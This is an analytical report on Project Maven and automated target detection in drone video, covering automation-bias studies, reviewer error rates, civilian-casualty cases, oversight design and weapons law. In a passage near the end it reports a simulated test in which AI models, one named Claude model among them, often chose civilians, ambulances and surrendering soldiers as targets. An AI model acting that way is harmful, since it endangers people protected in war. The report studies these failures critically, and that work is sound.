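Several experiments gave volunteers a few seconds and no second look. A trained analyst knows more than they did about what the video shows and can usually rewind it, zoom in or ask a colleague, so the experiments probably overstate how often an analyst with time to spare would accept a wrong label. An analyst watching a car chase may have no more time than the volunteers did.

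Other differences suggest the opposite. Analysts work long shifts, and a unit under fire may be waiting for their answer. Real targets are also far rarer. In Baker and colleagues' 2025 experiment, 40 per cent of the objects were targets, compared with 0.1 per cent of the vehicles in the earlier example. People who see a target two or three times a minute have little chance to become bored or start dismissing alerts by habit.

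Automation can still distract or mislead trained people. The marked tanks distracted a group that was half military. Horowitz and Kahn also cite two accidents with Patriot air-defence missiles in 2003 that killed three people. Failures in the system's automated tracking and identification contributed to both, as did an established practice of leaving it on its automated settings. None of these experiments measured how often working analysts accept a detector's mistakes in real surveillance video.

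### What a reviewer adds

In the rare-target example, the software produced an average of 1.8 true alerts and 40 false ones. Suppose a reviewer checks each alert, accepting 95 per cent of the true ones and rejecting 95 per cent of the false ones. About 1.7 true alerts and 2 false ones remain. The review raises the share of correct alerts from 4 to 46 per cent, but more than half of the approved alerts are still wrong. The reviewer also never sees the targets that the software missed, which average 0.2.

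This calculation assumes that the reviewer's error rate is the same whatever the software does. Suppose instead that the reviewer accepts some alerts without checking them and judges the rest as carefully as before.

| Alerts accepted unchecked | False alerts approved | True alerts approved | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 1.7 | 46% |
| 10% | 5.8 | 1.7 | 23% |
| 37% | 16.1 | 1.7 | 10% |
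| All | 40.0 | 1.8 | 4% |

Accepting one alert in ten unchecked halves the share that is correct. The 37 per cent comes from Baker and colleagues' 2026 results. If people copy the software in a fixed share of cases and otherwise judge equally well whether it is right or wrong, then:

share copied = accuracy with correct advice − accuracy with wrong advice

This gives about 37 per cent (87.1 − 50.2) for the instant advice and about 29 per cent for the delayed advice. These are rough figures from volunteers in a hurry, and an analyst might copy the advice much less.

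Reviewers can also make the same mistakes as the software without being influenced by its alerts. The 40 vehicles it wrongly flagged are likely to be those that look most like the target, so a reviewer who rejects 95 per cent of ordinary vehicles may reject a much smaller share of these.

After a shift with 40 false alerts, however, many reviewers might start dismissing alerts without looking. If a reviewer dismisses half the alerts unseen and judges the rest as before, they approve about 0.9 true alerts and 1 false one. The share of approved alerts that are correct is still 46 per cent, but the reviewer now finds only 43 per cent of the targets. Measuring only the precision of approved alerts would not reveal this drop.

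### Showing confidence

Displaying the software's confidence score could help reviewers spend more time on doubtful alerts, provided the score is calibrated for footage where targets are as rare as in theirs. Even then, reviewers may give the score the wrong weight. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* concludes that people tend to average a machine's judgement with their own, which gives too little weight to a machine much better than they are and too much to one much worse.

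A general statement about an AI's reliability seems to have little effect on whether people change their answers. When Horowitz and Kahn described the AI as extensively tested rather than still in testing, the rate at which people changed their answers rose by less than 2 percentage points. None of the experiments described here tested a confidence score that varied from one alert to the next, which is what an analyst would see.

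### Judging before seeing the advice

Participants in Holbrook and colleagues' study gave an answer before the robot spoke, but most still changed it when the robot disagreed. Making a judgement early therefore does little to protect people from being swayed if they are unsure of it. In the laboratory group, those who kept their answers had started out 66 per cent confident on average, compared with 49 per cent for those who changed them.

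Having analysts make their own judgement before they see the AI's advice may still help when there is something to inspect. Holbrook and colleagues mention an experiment on planning healthy meals in which prompts to think more carefully reduced overreliance on AI. They suggest giving people time to deliberate before the advice appears, or showing it only on request. Recording an analyst's judgement before and after the advice would also show how often they change a correct answer to a wrong one.

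A detector saves time by showing the analyst where to look, so watching all the footage unaided first would give up that saving. A compromise would be to show the analyst a flagged clip without its label and ask what is in it. The analyst would know that something had triggered an alert, but not whether the software had labelled it a truck or a missile launcher.

### Training on failures

Dixon and colleagues' experiment gives some indirect support for teaching people how their software fails. Students who knew that their aid missed failures caught nearly all of them, but did worse on their other task. They also had practice and immediate feedback, so the warning alone may not explain their success.

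A general warning seems much weaker. Baker and colleagues told their volunteers that the software was imperfect, and Holbrook and colleagues' robot described itself as fallible. Training would probably work better if it showed analysts examples of the specific errors they will meet, such as people missed in shade or wreckage labelled as tanks. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) draw on cases from driving, aviation and air defence, and recommend changing training, design and procedures together. These cases help explain how automation bias arises but do not measure how much training reduces it.

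### Seeded test cases

A supervisor could mix clips with known answers into the alerts and record which ones the analyst accepts. Airport screening software tests security staff in a similar way by adding pictures of weapons to X-rays of ordinary bags. Adding clips that contain targets would also make real targets seem less improbable, which might discourage analysts from dismissing alerts by habit.

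The test needs both true and false alerts, because an analyst who accepts every alert would score perfectly on a test with only true ones. It also needs many alerts, because an analyst who correctly rejects all 20 seeded false alerts could still have a true error rate on such alerts as high as 14 per cent. Showing that the rate is below 5 per cent would take about 60 false alerts, all correctly rejected. The test clips must look like the rest of the feed so that analysts don't learn to recognise them, and the system must keep the clips from reaching anyone who might act on them.

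### A second reviewer

If two reviewers make independent mistakes and both have to approve an alert, the false alerts left in the example fall from 2 to 0.1, and the true ones from 1.7 to 1.6. If both reviewers accept the same 37 per cent of alerts unchecked, the second reviewer reduces false alerts only from 16.1 to 14.9.

Baker and colleagues (2025) combined their volunteers' separate answers into simulated groups of eight. The majority of a group was right 99.0 per cent of the time when the software was right, but 42.6 per cent of the time when it was wrong, which was slightly less often than the average individual. The volunteers did not confer, and discussion might have exposed some mistakes or spread them.

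When the software was wrong in the 2026 experiment, simulated groups of eight were 100 per cent accurate with delayed advice and 74 per cent accurate with instant advice. The perfect score comes from only about 15 trials with wrong advice, but it fits the idea that extra reviewers help when they make different mistakes. The researchers' remedy was to estimate each person's judgement from brain signals recorded before they answered. In the 2025 experiment, this raised the groups' accuracy with wrong advice to 68.3 per cent, but the best individual reached 82.6 per cent.

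A second opinion is more independent if the reviewer can't see the software's label or the first reviewer's answer. The second reviewer should also see the surrounding video, because a close-up of a marked truck would leave out anyone standing just outside the frame. This review takes more of an analyst's time than approving a box drawn by the software, so a unit would probably have to reserve it for alerts that could lead to an attack.

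## What is known about strikes in which automated detection played a part?

No public investigation seems to have established that a false detection in aerial video led to a civilian's death. Journalists and monitoring groups have described several strikes in which detection software reportedly played a part, but armed forces hold most of the records that could confirm or refute these accounts.

To link a death to the software, an investigator would need evidence that it flagged that target, that somebody acted on the alert, and that the attack would otherwise have gone differently or not happened. Knowing that a headquarters was using Maven at the time isn't enough. The software can also contribute to a death without making a mistake. It may correctly detect a car whose passengers people then mistake for fighters, or a rocket launcher with a family living next door.

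### A vehicle near al-Baghdadi's compound

In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, a farm labourer named Barakat was on his way home with two friends after a day's work at an olive press. An air attack on their vehicle killed the friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and some use of his left hand.

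Most American surveillance was pointed at the compound. According to Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Maven detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander then called in the attack. The article is a joint project of The Intercept and Airwars, a group that records civilian harm from military action. Manson's 2026 book first made Maven's part in the raid public. The description of the attack comes from an interview Barakat gave to NPR in 2019.

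If this account is right, Barisha is the closest known case to a death that would not have happened without the software, because nobody was watching the vehicle until the alert. The software correctly detected a vehicle. The mistake was to treat its passengers as a threat, and a label such as "vehicle" is not evidence either way about that. The commander may have had very little time to find out more, since a vehicle travelling at 54 kilometres an hour covers 300 metres in 20 seconds.

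But the public evidence is thin. Nobody has published the video, the alert or when it appeared, so it is unclear whether an analyst checked the detection, what the commander heard about the vehicle, or whether somebody would soon have noticed it anyway. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. The Pentagon opened another review after an NPR investigation but never released the results. Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria*, an entry in a register of AI incidents, classes the evidence as press reporting only. It cites only Shabibi's article, so it adds no independent confirmation.

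### A student in al-Qaim

On the night of 2–3 February 2024, the United States attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in response to a drone attack that killed three American troops in Jordan. Later that month, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of Central Command (CENTCOM), the American headquarters for the Middle East, told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped identify the targets. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) describes this as the US military's first such public statement about individual strikes.

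One missile hit a parked car in al-Qaim, an Iraqi town near the Syrian border. The explosion killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student who had just stepped outside after hearing noise overhead. In late 2024, the Pentagon judged it "more likely than not" that the strike had killed two civilians. In July 2025 it confirmed the death of one man, whom Airwars identified as al-Rawi. His family had already received a two-line letter of condolence that did not explain what had happened.

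Airwars and The Independent, a British newspaper, then asked CENTCOM whether AI had caused the error. A spokesperson replied that an internal investigation had found no indication of AI at any point in the targeting process, and that CENTCOM had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described. Airwars treats these answers as apparently contradictory. They may be consistent, but only if the investigation had no record of whether the software was used. It would then have found no indication of AI either way, which makes the first answer much less reassuring. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm and found that they did not examine the technology used to choose targets.

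The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026) quotes Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law at Utrecht University, who concluded that the military was not keeping records that would let it trace how a target was selected. Such records may exist but have been inaccessible or unsearchable for the people answering the questions, and in either case the family is left without an explanation.

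Even a complete record might not show that the software was at fault. Al-Rawi was apparently a bystander, and the public accounts do not establish what the car was or why the Americans attacked it. Maven may have wrongly flagged the car, or correctly flagged it as belonging to a militia. Al-Rawi may also have come out too late for anyone to stop the missile. CENTCOM said that it had found no errors in the analysts' vetting or in the estimate of civilian harm, but did not publish the evidence. The case therefore establishes that the Americans carried out a strike and that a civilian died. Moore's statement makes it plausible that software helped to select the target, but no public evidence confirms that it did in this case. The statement was also not limited to drone video, since Maven was using other sensors by then.

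### Somalia before and after Maven

Comparing many strikes might reveal an effect that no single case can establish. Shabibi attempted this for Somalia, where Maven arrived at Baledogle airbase in December 2017, by comparing Airwars' records for the two years before that date with those for the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a blog post about Shabibi's article, gives these figures.

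| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The last row is calculated from the first two. If deaths per strike had stayed at 0.39, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19.

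The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from one in seven (about nine of 64) to one in five (about 31 of 153), but this is weak evidence that the underlying risk increased. If the risk had not changed and each strike were independent, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in four.

More importantly, the rules changed in March 2017, when President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, American forces had needed near certainty both that the target was present and that the strike would not harm civilians. Oladipo (2026), in *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump*, describes how the administration lowered that standard, moved approval away from the White House and let less senior commanders authorise strikes. The looser rules applied to less than half of Shabibi's earlier period and to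 all of the later one. They could explain both the larger number of strikes and the higher toll per strike without any contribution from software. Amnesty International blamed the broader mandate in a report on civilian deaths in Somalia (The Intercept, 2019).

Shabibi acknowledges these changes and a greater use of private contractors, and does not claim that Maven caused the increase. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), the version of the article that Airwars published, reports that the number of strikes Maven assisted is classified. That number may have been small at first, because the troops in Somalia had the early software disconnected for a time, but the comparison counts every strike after December 2017 in the Maven period.

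The choice of dates can also affect whether a before-and-after comparison makes Maven look harmful or beneficial. Garowe Online's *Under Trump, US military Ops in Somalia caused mass civilian deaths* reports an earlier Airwars comparison by president. It lists 67 confirmed and alleged American actions under George W. Bush and Barack Obama, with at least 59 civilian deaths, and 276 actions in Trump's first term, with at least 134. On those figures, deaths per action fell from 0.88 to 0.49, even though most of Trump's term came after Maven's arrival. The fall doesn't show that Maven saved lives, because the two sets of figures cover different kinds of operation over very different lengths of time.

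The death counts are uncertain too. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that American actions since 2007 have killed 91 to 167 civilians, counting only actions that the United States declared or probably carried out. The minimums in Shabibi's two periods add up to 104, more than Airwars' minimum for the whole campaign, so they probably include some less well-supported claims. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019, so the people recording them changed partway through the later period.

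It can be hard to establish even whether a strike killed anyone. In November 2025, residents of the Jamaame area reported civilian deaths during an operation that combined air strikes with ground fighting. US Africa Command (AFRICOM) confirmed carrying out strikes there but did not accept responsibility for the reported 10 to 12 deaths. UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link civilian deaths near Jamaame to US strikes* explains that the command requires a preponderance of evidence, meaning that its responsibility must be more likely than not. A monitoring network led by the UN refugee agency counted 12 dead, but its data could not show which force killed each person.

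Shabibi's more careful conclusion is that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate in Somalia. That is a fair reply to claims that it did, but these data would not reveal a modest benefit, because the change in rules could easily have outweighed it. A better test would compare strikes with and without Maven under the same rules, against similar targets and in similar places. Only the military has the records to do that.

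### The war with Iran

The United States has used Maven far more heavily in its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that more than 1,000 targets were struck in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. No published investigation appears to tie any of those strikes to an automated detection in video.

The attack on a girls' school in Minab, early in the war, drew the most attention. It killed more than 150 people, or over 170 according to Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*. That report said at the end of March that the Pentagon was investigating whether Maven had played a role. The school had once been part of a military base. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes a preliminary CENTCOM assessment that American intelligence maps failed to show the building had long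 been in civilian use. The article also states that the school had been added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials told The New York Times in March that the likely cause was human error, not new technology.

Both explanations could be true. People failed to update the map, and software may then have helped to turn an old entry into a target faster than anyone checked it. This would be a different failure from a false detection, because a detector could have correctly labelled the school "building" without exposing the mistake. Somebody watching live video for a few hours might well have seen children arriving, so the case may be better evidence of missing surveillance than of faulty detection.

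In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says Maven has about 179 data feeds and that its language models speed up the handling of targets but do not find them by computer vision. "AI-assisted" could therefore mean that software spotted a launcher in a drone's video, or that it summarised a file about a building somebody had chosen years before.

Similar caution applies to other campaigns. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the United States accepted that two strikes in Yemen in 2025 had killed more than 140 civilians. Maven has detected rocket launchers in Yemen, but one of these strikes hit a port, which can be found without automated detection.

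### A drone with no pilot

The best physical evidence comes from Ukraine and concerns a weapon that processed its own video without an analyst. On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone exploded beside an apartment building in the city of Zaporizhzhia, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a teenage student, and two men, Oleksiy Svirin and Roman Karpiy. DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation whose sources were Ukrainian air defence commanders and the forensic team that examined the wreckage.

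According to them, Russian operators sent the drone towards a petrol station, and its software chose the exact target once the drone got close. The target was most likely the station's propane tanks, which the software had been trained to recognise. The drone failed to get round the apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering there.

Wreckage from this attack and others like it had no radio antenna but contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin, from a family of small computers on which researchers have run aerial detectors. The missing antenna alone is weak evidence that the drones selected their own targets, because a drone can fly to fixed coordinates without one. But the computer was not encrypted, and Ukrainian officials said they could read the terrain images it used for navigation and the code that specified which objects to attack. A defence analyst cited by DroneXL called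 these the first documented deaths from a Russian drone that selects its own targets.

This evidence is much stronger than the evidence for al-Qaim, although it comes from one side in the war. The code can show what the drone was built to attack but not, without a flight log, whether the software had detected a tank before the crash. According to the published account, the immediate cause of the deaths was the drone's failure to avoid a building, not the software mistaking people for a target. The lack of a pilot still matters, because nobody could steer the drone away or call off the attack.

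People had also chosen to send the drone to a city petrol station. Russian drones hit petrol stations in Zaporizhzhia 54 times in 24 days that July, according to the city's acting mayor. A perfect propane-tank detector would have made those attacks more accurate but no safer for people buying fuel.

### Mistakes by people watching video

People have misread drone video, with fatal results, when no detection software was involved. On 21 February 2010, a Predator crew in Nevada followed three vehicles for several hours in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, believing the passengers were Taliban fighters about to attack American troops. Analysts in Florida reported seeing children, but the crew doubted them and played the sightings down. Helicopters then attacked, killing as many as 23 civilians. Major General Timothy McHale, who investigated for the US military, blamed inaccurate and unprofessional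 reporting by the Predator crew, among other failures.

During the American withdrawal from Kabul in August 2021, drone crews followed an aid worker's white Toyota for about eight hours and mistook it for a car carrying a bomb. The resulting strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Kraus notes that Maven played no part in it. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, later found that the video showed a child at the scene two minutes before the launch, though he thought this was easy to miss in real time.

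On 1 April 2018, an American strike near El Buur in Somalia hit a pickup truck. AFRICOM announced that it had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians, but admitted a year later that a woman and a child were among the dead (The Intercept, 2019). The woman, Luul, had been sitting in the passenger seat with her daughter Mariam on her lap, where her brother saw them as he drove past. The Pentagon's investigation accepted both deaths but found that the troops had followed standard procedures (Pulitzer Center, 2023).

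The El Buur strike is usually described as a case of human misidentification, and nothing public suggests otherwise. But it happened four months after Maven reached Somalia, so it would fall in the later period of Shabibi's comparison. There seems to be no public information on whether any software processed the video of the truck.

There are other such cases. Airwars' *Research and Investigations* lists a 2023 study of declassified Pentagon files that found errors in strikes in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria, ranging from faulty surveillance to mistaking children for weapons. These cases don't give an error rate for human analysts, because investigators study strikes that went wrong, and there is no casualty file for the thousands of hours in which analysts correctly warned that somebody was a civilian. Any deaths that software has prevented are missing from the records for the same reason.

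### Could software have prevented them?

Supporters of Maven argue that AI could have prevented some mistaken strikes. One member of the team wrote that the ten people killed in Kabul would have lived if the Pentagon had put AI on its drone feeds sooner, and blamed Google's resistance to the project for the delay. Another, who had witnessed a friendly-fire attack in 2011, told Manson that an algorithm would never have taken that shot.

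The best evidence for automated detection is an incident in Manson's book, which the review *Point, click, destroy* describes. American forces were about to launch a drone strike when an analyst noticed a shepherd walking into view. The analyst had taken 40 seconds to see him, but when the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected him in less than one second. A person can walk more than 50 metres in 40 seconds, so the delay matters a great deal just before a launch. However, this was one man in one clip, and the review does not report how often the software mistook objects such as rocks or bushes for people.

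Software could plausibly have helped in Kabul in the same way. If it had put a box marked "person" around the child two minutes before launch, the crew would have had time to stop. But it would have done little to correct the original mistake, because the crew could already see a car, a man and the containers he was loading, and had misjudged what they meant. Correct labels might even have seemed to support their theory.

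In Uruzgan, the analysts had already given the warning a detector would have given, and the crew did not accept it. An alert might have made a difference if it had gone straight to the ground commander, who relied on the crew's account of the video. At El Buur, the truck's roof would probably have hidden Luul and Mariam from a detector while they were on the road. A tracker that recorded who got into the truck might have helped if the camera was filming at the time and the software could tell a child from an adult.

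The argument for automation is strongest where the software only warns of people near a target that others have already chosen. A false alarm then causes a short delay, and a miss leaves the crew no worse off as long as they keep looking for themselves. When the software proposes targets, a false alarm can start an attack. Long after its deployment in Ukraine, Maven was still producing ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed, or about one for every three circles with a radius of 100 metres. That rate might be tolerable for a warning system, but across a whole province it would produce a great many false targets.

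A test from November 2026 gives reason to doubt that more capable models will recognise and spare civilians. Vals AI, an American start-up, gave leading American and Chinese models drone and satellite images in simulated combat operations. Minval Politika's *Нейросети научились выбирать цели для убийства* ("Neural networks have learned to choose targets for killing") reports that the models often selected civilians, ambulances, and wounded or surrendering soldiers as targets. In one scenario, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 targeted the Minab school 70 per cent of the time. The test used general-purpose models in a simulation, so it doesn't measure how Maven performs, but it is evidence against the claim that a machine would have noticed what people overlooked at Minab.

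Fewer mistakes per strike might not mean fewer deaths overall. Kraus points out that more efficient targeting could lead commanders to order more strikes, including in places where civilians are at risk. If software cut civilian deaths per strike by a quarter but commanders ordered twice as many strikes, total civilian deaths would rise by half.

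## What would make human oversight of automated detection effective?

Human oversight of a detector is effective if it makes wrongful attacks less likely. Having a person approve every target doesn't ensure that, because the person may lack the time or evidence to notice a mistake. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real power to do so.

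### What a reviewer needs

In Gaube and colleagues' framework, overseers have to receive the right information, notice the part that matters, interpret it correctly and be able to act on it. The researchers tried the framework on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, but not targeting. The same conditions plausibly hold for someone deciding whether a truck in drone video is a rocket launcher.

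The reviewer needs the original video, including the minutes before the alert. A cropped image with a box around a truck doesn't show who got into it or who is standing next to it. The reviewer also needs evidence that doesn't depend on the alert, such as a radar contact or the opinion of an analyst who hasn't seen the label. A report from another headquarters doesn't help if it was copied from the same alert.

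It also matters how often recent alerts of the same kind, in the same area and at the same threshold, were wrong. A confidence score of 0.9 doesn't provide this error rate unless somebody has calibrated the scores on local footage.

Finally, the reviewer must be able to refuse. In Uruzgan, the drone crew played down analysts' reports of children. A right to object has little effect if others can ignore the objection without giving a reason. Gaube and colleagues add that productivity goals can reward people for accepting an AI's output quickly. A unit that praises its staff for the number of targets they process gives them a reason to approve. The software should also treat a missing response as a refusal, so that no target goes forward because the reviewer was busy.

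Commanders who know the detector's error rate can tell from the rejection rate alone whether reviewers are rejecting too few alerts. For example, if 40 of every 100 alerts are wrong and reviewers reject two, at least 38 of the 98 alerts they approve are wrong.

### How long each review can take

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, or one every 86 seconds. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in September that Maven had helped them strike 13,000 targets in 38 days (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). That is about 342 a day, or one every four minutes.

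These are the intervals between strikes across the whole force. They don't show how long anyone spent on a target, because many people can review different targets at once:

time per target = reviewers on duty × minutes available ÷ number of targets

The time also depends on how many targets the staff prepared before the war. The table shows the average for 1,000 targets in 24 hours. The last column assumes that 800 of them already had a full file and needed only a ten-minute recheck.

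| Reviewers on duty at any moment | Time per target if all 1,000 are new | Time per new target if 800 need only a recheck |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 minutes | None: the rechecks alone take too long |
| 20 | 29 minutes | 1 hour 44 minutes |
| 100 | 2 hours 24 minutes | 11 hours 20 minutes |

Keeping twenty reviewers on duty day and night takes about 60 people working eight-hour shifts. These figures are based on reviewers taking no breaks and targets arriving at a steady rate.

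Armed forces can study a fixed site such as an air base for months, so a target struck on the first day may have had a long review. Nobody seems to have published how many of the 1,000 had one. Old files go out of date, as appears to have happened with the school at Minab, so someone needs to check a prepared target again shortly before the attack. A mobile launcher that appears during the war has no file. Adding reviewers won't give anyone more time to examine it if it is about to fire or drive away.

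Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026) reports that Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, and that about 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps matched the output of a 2,000-person targeting cell from the Iraq war. If 20 people split 1,000 recommendations an hour between them, they would have an average of 72 seconds to review each one. The two figures may well describe different situations, and the first is the number of recommendations Maven can generate, not the number people approved.

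The reduction in staff still matters because if a hundredth of the people handle the same number of targets, each target gets a hundredth of the human attention. This is dangerous only if the software has replaced checks, rather than chores such as retyping coordinates. Stanley told an audience in March that a targeting task he had just demonstrated on Maven used to take hours, but the public accounts don't show how much of that time was spent on checks.

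The best-known example of hasty review comes from Gaza. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) cites +972 Magazine's reporting on Lavender, an Israeli system that named suspected members of armed groups. Intelligence officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each name, in many cases confirming only that the target was male. Lavender did not detect objects in video, so the case is not evidence about detectors. But in 20 seconds, a video reviewer could not watch even the minute before an alert at normal speed.

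### Maven's expansion in 2026

In a letter on 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that the Maven Smart System become a program of record, a formal status with stable long-term funding, by the end of September, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters report. He also ordered that oversight of Maven move from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency to Stanley's office within 30 days, and made the Army responsible for future contracts with Palantir, which builds the system. There seems to be no public confirmation that the Pentagon met the September deadline.

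Maven grew from about 50,000 users in January to over 100,000 by 22 September, according to a senior official at a conference Harper covered. Many of these users probably never handle a target, but those who do need training on the errors the software makes in their own area, and it is hard to train so many people well in nine months.

Stanley is one of Maven's most enthusiastic public advocates and described its results as "magic on the battlefield". If the transfer went ahead as ordered, his office also oversees the system, which is a good reason to have somebody else test it.

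Croxton (2026) reports in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems the military used to analyse data. A single platform makes it easier to keep a complete record of how people chose a target. But a fault in that platform can reach every headquarters, and two reports of the same launcher are more likely to come from the same detection.

NATO bought its own version in March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, which runs its military operations. The Pentagon's directives don't bind the other members, and each has its own legal duties. A country that supplies the aircraft for a strike would therefore need to know how the shared software produced the target.

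### Distinction and feasible precautions

The law of armed conflict applies to the people who plan and order an attack, whatever software they use. The principle of distinction allows them to attack only military targets, not civilians or civilian property. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also requires them to take constant care to spare civilians, do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but Human Rights Watch also cites the Red Cross's study of customary law, which binds states regardless of which treaties they have joined.

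"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones, so the law sets no minimum time for checking a target. Troops under fire may have to decide with less checking than planners who can study a warehouse for a week.

Human Rights Watch argues that an attacker who chooses a fast, AI-driven method can't use lack of time to excuse skipping precautions. This argument is strongest for fixed targets. A building will still be there tomorrow, so a commander who gives a reviewer one minute to check it has chosen that time limit. The argument is weaker for a launcher that is about to fire, because the enemy has created the urgency and people may die if the attack is delayed.

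Human Rights Watch argues that attackers need to be able to foresee how their methods will perform, and therefore need adequate tests. A commander in a particular country probably cannot judge whether an alert is enough verification if nobody knows how often the detector mistakes buses for launchers there.

A similar argument supports a duty to know when AI was used, although Article 57 doesn't mention AI or require a log. A state can hardly show that it did everything feasible to verify a target if it can't say where the identification came from. It also can't correct a faulty detector if it doesn't know which attacks the detector influenced. The Utrecht law professor Jessica Dorsey criticised American record-keeping over the al-Qaim strike on similar practical grounds.

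A duty to report AI in military software could be limited to software whose output can add a target to a list, change its priority or remove it. One objection to a broader duty is that so much military software now includes some form of AI that reporting all of it would be useless.

### Weapons rules and software that only advises

The main American policy on autonomy in weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. The Pentagon last updated it in January 2023, and Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, reported that the core of the directive had not changed. Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when to use force. An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets by itself once someone has activated it, whereas a semi-autonomous one attacks only targets that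 an operator has selected.

According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), the Pentagon's directive on these systems doesn't apply to unarmed platforms or to systems the Pentagon doesn't consider weapon systems. It may therefore not cover headquarters software that draws boxes on video and recommends targets, because the software can't fire anything and a person makes the decision. The directive would be more likely to apply if the same detector were part of an armed drone, since its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions such as pointing out possible targets to an operator. Yet a false detection at headquarters could do as much harm as one on the drone.

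The software is still subject to the law of armed conflict if it falls outside the directive, but the directive's requirements for review and testing before use may not apply. The strictest requirement is a review by senior officials, which has seldom mattered in practice, even for weapons. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that the directive had not yet required any weapon to go through this review. The deputy secretary can also waive most of the review in cases of urgent military need.

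*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the software kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefers to update the existing definitions. CSIS's approach would have the advantage of requiring testers to examine the detector, tracker, coordinates and target ranking together, but a very broad definition could also cover maps and weather forecasts.

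On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and told it to review the new text every year. No updated text seems to have become public. The memorandum requires testing and calls for AI that people can monitor and correct. It also makes commanders accountable, but that passage concerns free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy, and doesn't mention civilians at risk from an attack.

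The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April. The text is not public, but Bloomberg reviewed it for NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. According to the doctrine, humans currently initiate actions, but in future systems AI would initiate them while people monitor, and the speed of war may require complete autonomy. The doctrine also warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight, and has new material on reducing civilian harm. If people move from approving attacks to monitoring them, an unanswered request would allow an attack instead of stopping it.

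In June the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed stricter rules in its draft of the annual defence bill. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the systems covered would have to let people supervise and stop them, and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures and near misses. Near misses, which effectively include false targets that an analyst rejects, are valuable because they reveal faults before anyone dies.

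Governments also discussed military AI in Geneva in June, in informal exchanges that the UN General Assembly set up. Human Rights Watch asked them for an immediate moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions. The exchanges could not produce binding law, and they do not seem to have led to any agreed rule. The moratorium as worded would still allow software that only warns of people near a target, which is the use with the strongest argument for it.

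### The dispute over speed

American officials say faster software gives commanders better information and leaves the decisions to people. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Palantir says that people select and approve the targets.

Pierson makes the fullest case for speed, in a paper that the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank, published as the author's own views. Pierson wants software to search all imagery first, with manual searching as an exception that needs justification. Pierson's model is radiology, where software can look for tumours while doctors remain responsible for the diagnosis. Pierson also argues that analysts often hold AI to a higher standard than people, and that they fall back on manual review because doctrine doesn't cover how to handle confidence scores or how errors carry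 over from one step to the next.

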